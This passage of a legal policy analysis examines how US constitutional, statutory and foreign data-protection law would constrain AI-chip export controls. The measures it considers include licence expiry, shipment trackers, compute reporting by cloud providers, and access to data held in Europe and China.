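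A buyer who accepts the terms at purchase doesn't necessarily give up the right to a hearing. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a Florida woman bought a stove and a stereo on instalments, under a contract that let the seller take them back if she missed payments. After a dispute, a sheriff's officer seized them before any judge had heard her side. The Supreme Court held that the contract hadn't waived her right to be heard first. A court would be less sympathetic to a large AI developer whose lawyers negotiated the purchase, but a clear waiver would still be safer for the government than a clause saying only that the licence expires.

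Kansas law similarly treats accepting a kennel licence as consent to inspections. The Tenth Circuit nevertheless sent a case over the law back to the lower court to determine whether the kennel business is closely regulated.

Petrie's firmware update is a harder case because it would add expiry to chips already sold without it. Their owners never agreed to expiry, so a compulsory update followed by a refusal to renew would look much more like a shutdown order. If Nvidia refused the renewal for its own commercial reasons, the Constitution wouldn't apply, and the owner would have to rely on the contract.

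The length of the licence affects fairness to the chip's owner as well as smuggling. With a 30-day term, a regulator can announce on day 10 that it plans to refuse the renewal and hold a hearing before day 30, while the chip keeps running. A one-day licence leaves no time for a hearing before the chip stops. Under either term, shutdowns caused by a backlog at the licensing office would be harder to defend, because no one would have found fault with the chips' owners. Renewing licences automatically until an official decides would prevent these shutdowns, but smugglers would also benefit from the delay.

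### Owners outside the United States

Most of these protections don't extend to a Malaysian company with chips in Malaysia. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), US agents arranged with Mexican police to search a suspected drug trafficker's homes in Mexico without a US warrant. The suspect, a Mexican citizen, was already in US custody in California. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover the search of his property abroad because he had no substantial voluntary connection to the United States.

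The United States could therefore require location reports from a foreign owner's chips with little Fourth Amendment risk, but it would have to be much more careful about requiring them from a company in Texas. This is one legal reason to start with exports, as the Chip Security Act does. The foreign owner can still object under local law or buy chips from another supplier.

Fourth Amendment protection depends on who owns the chip as well as where it is. Americans keep Fourth Amendment rights abroad, so a US cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could argue that a search there was unreasonable. But the Second Circuit held in 2008 that US agents don't need a warrant to search a US citizen's property overseas.

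Foreign investors with property in the United States have some protection too. Ralls, a US company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and in 2012 President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the order. A Chinese-owned data centre in Virginia could ask for the same before a shutdown, although the government could keep classified evidence secret.

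### Trackers hidden in chip shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought might go to China. The report, carried in The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relies on unnamed sources. The government hasn't officially confirmed the practice, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. Two people in the supply chain said one 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

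The main precedent is *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police investigating a drug case put a GPS device on a car and tracked it for 28 days without a valid warrant. The Supreme Court held that attaching a device to someone's property to gather information is a search. If agents opened a crate that already belonged to a US buyer and hid a tracker in it, *Jones* would apply, and they would need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement.

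According to The Citizen, a company that isn't under investigation sometimes consents to a tracker. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), federal agents hid a beeper in a can of ether with the seller's consent before the suspects received it, and the Supreme Court found that the installation violated nobody's rights. If Dell agreed to a tracker while it still owned the servers, the buyer would have a weak complaint about the installation. The buyer might have a stronger complaint about the monitoring, because the Court in *Karo* objected to agents following the beeper inside a private house, though a commercial warehouse gets less protection than a house.

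Customs officers can also generally search goods leaving the country without a warrant, though they sometimes get one anyway. In a 1985 case, they got a search warrant before putting a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport. One source told Reuters that agents sometimes use only administrative approval, but that a warrant makes the evidence easier to use in a criminal trial. Once a shipment reaches a foreign buyer, *Verdugo-Urquidez* removes most of the remaining objections.

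A hidden tracker is easier to justify legally than a ping check on every chip, because agents choose a particular shipment and can tell a judge why they suspect it. It can also detect that chips have been moved while they are still switched off in their boxes, which a ping can't. But smugglers can find and remove it. China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely search diverted servers for trackers, and a US court filing from August 2025 describes one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully for them. Removing a location check built into the chip's firmware would take much more skill.

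## Speech, secrecy and data-protection limits

A report that complies with the Fourth Amendment may still break another law. A cloud company can object that the government is forcing it to speak, and a US privacy statute stops it from volunteering many customer records. Data centres in Europe and China also have to obey local law, whatever BIS requires.

### Reporting a figure or giving an opinion

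The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence companies or make them speak. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, so the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court set an easier test for some business disclosures and let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. According to Lu, the disclosure must be purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and it must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest.

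Lu thinks a duty to report names, payment details or the compute used in a training run would survive a First Amendment challenge. Cloud companies already record these facts, and national security is a substantial interest. Providers could argue that customers would evade the rule by splitting jobs, but she expects courts to defer to the government on that point. *Zauderer* concerned what a business tells its customers, so it doesn't perfectly fit a report to a regulator. But companies routinely file factual reports with the government, and few courts would want to put all those reporting requirements in doubt.

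A duty to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous is harder to defend under the First Amendment. In its cloud proposal, the Department of Commerce (2024) covered models that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity", including disinformation and the discovery of security flaws. A provider that knows only how many chips a customer rents would have to guess, and Lu argues that a guess may not count as purely factual. She cites a 2023 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists didn't broadly agree that it causes cancer. Scientists agree even less about which AI models are dangerous. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online companies write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful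 material.

Careful drafting could avoid most of this problem. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary set technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. If the rule relied only on numerical thresholds, the government would make the judgement and the provider would report only that a customer had exceeded one. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose members include cloud companies, asked for criteria that providers can observe. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts and cloud companies, wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications. A provider that passed on a certification would also be reporting a fact, that the customer had made the statement, although the customer might be lying.

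The coalition also disputed Commerce's estimate of the burden, which it says was 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check. It cited a survey of banks that found costs of $500 to $4,500 per check. For 10,000 customers, the total would be $390,000 using Commerce's estimate and at least $5 million using the bank figures. The bank figures are probably too high for cloud companies, because banks also have to investigate where a client's money comes from.

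### Orders to write decryption software

Lu's argument against forcing providers to write decryption software starts from court rulings that treat code as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that programming languages can express ideas, as equations do, though it later withdrew the decision. The Sixth Circuit also treated encryption code as protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

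Lu then argues that a cloud company's encryption expresses its views on privacy, which it also advertises. Making the company build a way around the encryption would force it to contradict its own promises. She relies on *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't make a driver display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. Applying strict scrutiny, she accepts that safety is a compelling interest but thinks a tool for opening every customer's data would be far too broad. Few customers train dangerous models, and those who do could add their own encryption.

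The closest real dispute began in 2016, when a federal judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court decided whether the order violated Apple's free-speech rights.

The best counter-argument is that decryption software is a tool, and the government can regulate tools. In *Defense Distributed v. Platkin* (2023), a New Jersey federal court distinguished code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. *Bernstein* and *Junger* involved people who wanted to publish code for others to read, but a decryption program on Amazon's servers would instruct a machine, and Amazon wouldn't have to publish or endorse it. Lu replies that code can be both functional and expressive.

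Her reply works for published code but goes too far for product design. If a public promise could turn a technical requirement into compelled speech, companies could escape regulation by advertising against it. For example, Nvidia could refuse to write firmware for chip licences because it has promised no kill switches. Since 1994, US law has also required phone companies to build networks that police can wiretap, though it doesn't make them decrypt messages when only the customer has the key. A court might well treat a decryption order as product regulation. The customers' Fourth Amendment objection would then be stronger than the provider's speech objection.

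### What a cloud company may not volunteer

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly to protect information that the third-party doctrine leaves exposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) explains that it covers cloud companies as well as email and phone companies. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company that offers such a service to the public may not knowingly give the government a customer's records unless an exception applies. The process that officials need depends on the information:

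- **Basic account details.** An administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge if a statute allows it, is enough for a customer's name, address, network address, payment details, session times and type of service.
- **Other records.** Officials generally need the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order. For a court order, they must give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
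- **Contents.** Officials can use a warrant without telling the customer. If they do notify the customer, the Act also lets them use a subpoena or court order for data in cloud storage, though the Fourth Amendment may still require a warrant.

A FLOP total isn't on the list of basic account details, so it appears to belong in the second group. A monthly report on every large customer couldn't meet the standard for a court order, because most of those customers wouldn't be under investigation. The Act therefore protects a FLOP total more strongly than a customer's name, even though the total probably has little constitutional protection.

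The rules on contents cover data that a customer sends to a cloud company for processing and data that the processing creates. Training data and the resulting weights fit that description quite well. But the protection applies only if the provider isn't authorised to read the data for other purposes. Ordinary cloud contracts probably meet that condition. It is less clear that AI companies meet it if they screen their users' conversations or train new models on them.

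Investigators already seem to be using the Act to get chatbot records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In a 2025 child-exploitation case, they knew a suspect only by his online name. He had told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had sent that prompt. The investigators did not need a general reporting law because they already had a suspect and a reason to search.

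A provider may, but need not, disclose records or contents without legal process if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A developer could use this exception if a user described a plan to release a pathogen the next day, but not merely because a customer's training run had passed 10^25 FLOP. For a hacking campaign that threatens nobody's life, the developer might rely instead on a separate exception for protecting its own rights or property.

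### Fitting a reporting law to the Act

SIIA argued that the 2024 cloud proposal conflicted with the Act, because no exception covered the reports and an agency can't override a statute with a rule. This is convincing, because the Act lists particular kinds of legal process and a standing rule isn't one of them. Commerce could have replied that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal lets the government demand information about transactions, but that wouldn't have resolved the conflict. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also doubted that the emergency-powers law allowed Commerce to regulate the transmission of information at all.

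SIIA also argued, less convincingly, that continuously logging customers' IP addresses would amount to using a pen register (a device that records where communications come from or go to), which is illegal without a court order. But federal law lets providers log this information to run and protect their own services, and they routinely do so.

Congress could remove the conflict by adding an exception, as it did for the reports of child sexual abuse that online platforms must send to a national clearinghouse. A similar exception for compute reports could name the permitted fields and the recipient, and exclude the contents of communications. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* lists no changes since 2018, so cloud companies have no such exception.

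Without a new statute, a regulator could ask for combined figures. The Justice Department holds that the Act doesn't stop companies from sharing aggregate, de-identified records that contain no communications. A cloud company could then report how much compute it had sold to all its foreign customers. This would work less well for the largest training runs, because if only one customer could afford 10^26 FLOP, the total might identify that customer.

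The Act also lets companies give records, though not contents, to anyone outside government. That may cover the records that data centres give their chip suppliers under the remote-access rule. If BIS asked the suppliers for those records, a customer could object that it was using them to get information it couldn't demand directly. The Act doesn't restrict chip owners from reporting their own use, so it wouldn't stop a regulator from asking for meter readings when an owner renews a chip licence.

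### Who can see BIS's copy

The confidentiality provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers information that BIS collects through licence applications, required reports and investigations. A competitor couldn't normally get this information through a freedom-of-information request. The Commerce Secretary may release it if that is in the national interest, and congressional committees can demand it.

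BIS may also share information with other agencies for enforcement. The law keeps a neocloud's information from rivals and journalists, but foreign customers may be more worried about the rest of the US government. The protection covers only information collected under that Act. The 2024 cloud proposal was based on emergency powers instead, so companies would have had to rely mainly on the general protections for trade secrets and confidential business information.

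### Accounts and machines in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. A company's monthly FLOP total isn't personal data, but a record of when one of its engineers signed in is. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2016), the EU's highest court held that even a temporary IP address can be personal data if the website operator has a legal way to identify the user. A chip's temperature, serial number or firmware hash normally doesn't identify anyone, but a log of the chip's use becomes personal data once the company can link it to someone's account.

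A company needs a legal basis under GDPR to report personal data. An obligation under US law doesn't count, because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law. The company would probably have to claim a legitimate interest in complying with the US law and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. It must also send only the data that the purpose requires. If a German manufacturer crosses a compute threshold, its name and FLOP total should be enough, without its engineers' sign-in records.

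Sending personal data abroad requires a further justification. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework allows transfers to US companies that have joined it. BIS can't join because it isn't a company, so reporting directly to BIS would need other grounds, such as a treaty or one of GDPR's narrow exceptions. The EU's highest court struck down the framework's predecessor in 2020, and SIIA warned that the 2024 proposal could damage confidence in the current one. That concern is reasonable for compulsory logs of IP addresses, but not for chip temperatures.

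US providers can't avoid the problem by storing the data in Europe. Congress amended the Stored Communications Act in 2018 to deal with data stored abroad, as the law firm Willkie notes. With the right legal process, US officials can demand records that a US provider controls, even if they are stored in Frankfurt and EU law restricts their transfer.

### A data centre in Frankfurt

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals with foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU. Article 32 requires those companies to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. They can comply with a foreign order that rests on an international agreement. Without an agreement, if an order risks such a conflict, the foreign legal system must meet three conditions:

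1. It requires orders to be specific, proportionate and reasoned, for example by linking the request to a suspect.
2. A court there can review the company's objection.
3. That court can take into account the interests that EU law protects.

Even then, the company may hand over only the minimum, and it must usually tell its customer first.

Suppose a cloud company in Frankfurt rents out 10,000 US-designed chips, and a US rule requires it to send Washington each chip's location, serial number and hourly use. Reporting the location and serial number probably wouldn't conflict with EU law, but hourly use might reveal a customer's trade secrets, which EU law protects. If it did, the rule would fail the first condition, because it covers every chip without naming a suspect.

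An order covering 200 chips that BIS believed had been diverted would probably meet the first condition, but it might fail the second, because US export law exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The company might then have to choose between breaking EU law and losing its supply of US chips.

Article 32 wouldn't apply if the company used all the chips itself, because it wouldn't be providing a cloud service. It is also harder to apply when a cloud company sends readings to Nvidia under a contract, as with Fleet Intelligence. No government has ordered that transfer, and by the time BIS asks Nvidia for the readings, they may already be in the United States. A cautious US rule would require only ping replies and leave the usage records in Frankfurt. Alternatively, the two governments could agree on access in a treaty.

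### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator said it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely.

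Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and published a longer argument against kill switches a few days later. The regulator's announcement gave few details, and a reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who was sceptical for that reason. A remote command couldn't reach a chip in an air-gapped data centre, although a hidden timer could stop it.

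In August, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had told some suppliers to pause work on it. Outsiders can't tell how much the security concern mattered, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the regulator had cited calls in the US Congress for tracking on exported chips. A bill that hadn't passed had already given China a reason, or a pretext, to distrust chips that Nvidia said contained no tracking. This supports Nvidia's argument that built-in controls would drive away foreign customers.

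China's Data Security Law would also obstruct reports from chips that Nvidia sells there legally. It bars organisations in China from giving data stored in the country to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. BIS could block sales to a buyer who wouldn't report, but a buyer who agreed might be breaking Chinese law.

The table shows how these limits apply to reports that a cloud company sends directly to the US government. The third column gives the usual legal process under the Stored Communications Act, and the last column covers the case where the company holds the data in the EU.

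| Field | Free speech | Stored Communications Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | Plain fact, probably lawful to require | Probably no limit unless it reveals something about a customer | Data Act, but probably little conflict |
| Hours used | Plain fact | Subpoena if they count as session times, otherwise a court order | Data Act, and GDPR if linked to a person |
| Total FLOP | Plain fact | Court order, warrant or consent | Data Act if it reveals trade secrets |
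| Customer's name and payment details | Plain fact | Subpoena | GDPR if the customer is a person, otherwise the Data Act |
| IP addresses | Plain fact | Subpoena | GDPR if the company can identify the user |
| Workload type | Fact if the provider knows it, less secure if it must guess | Court order, warrant or consent | Data Act if it reveals trade secrets |
| Whether a model is dangerous | Opinion, so less secure | Court order, warrant or consent | Data Act if it reveals trade secrets |
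| Code, training data and weights | Disputed if the provider must write decryption tools | Usually a warrant | Data Act for trade secrets, GDPR for data about people |
| Chat logs | Probably lawful to require if the provider can already read them | Usually a warrant, though the Act's coverage is less certain | GDPR |
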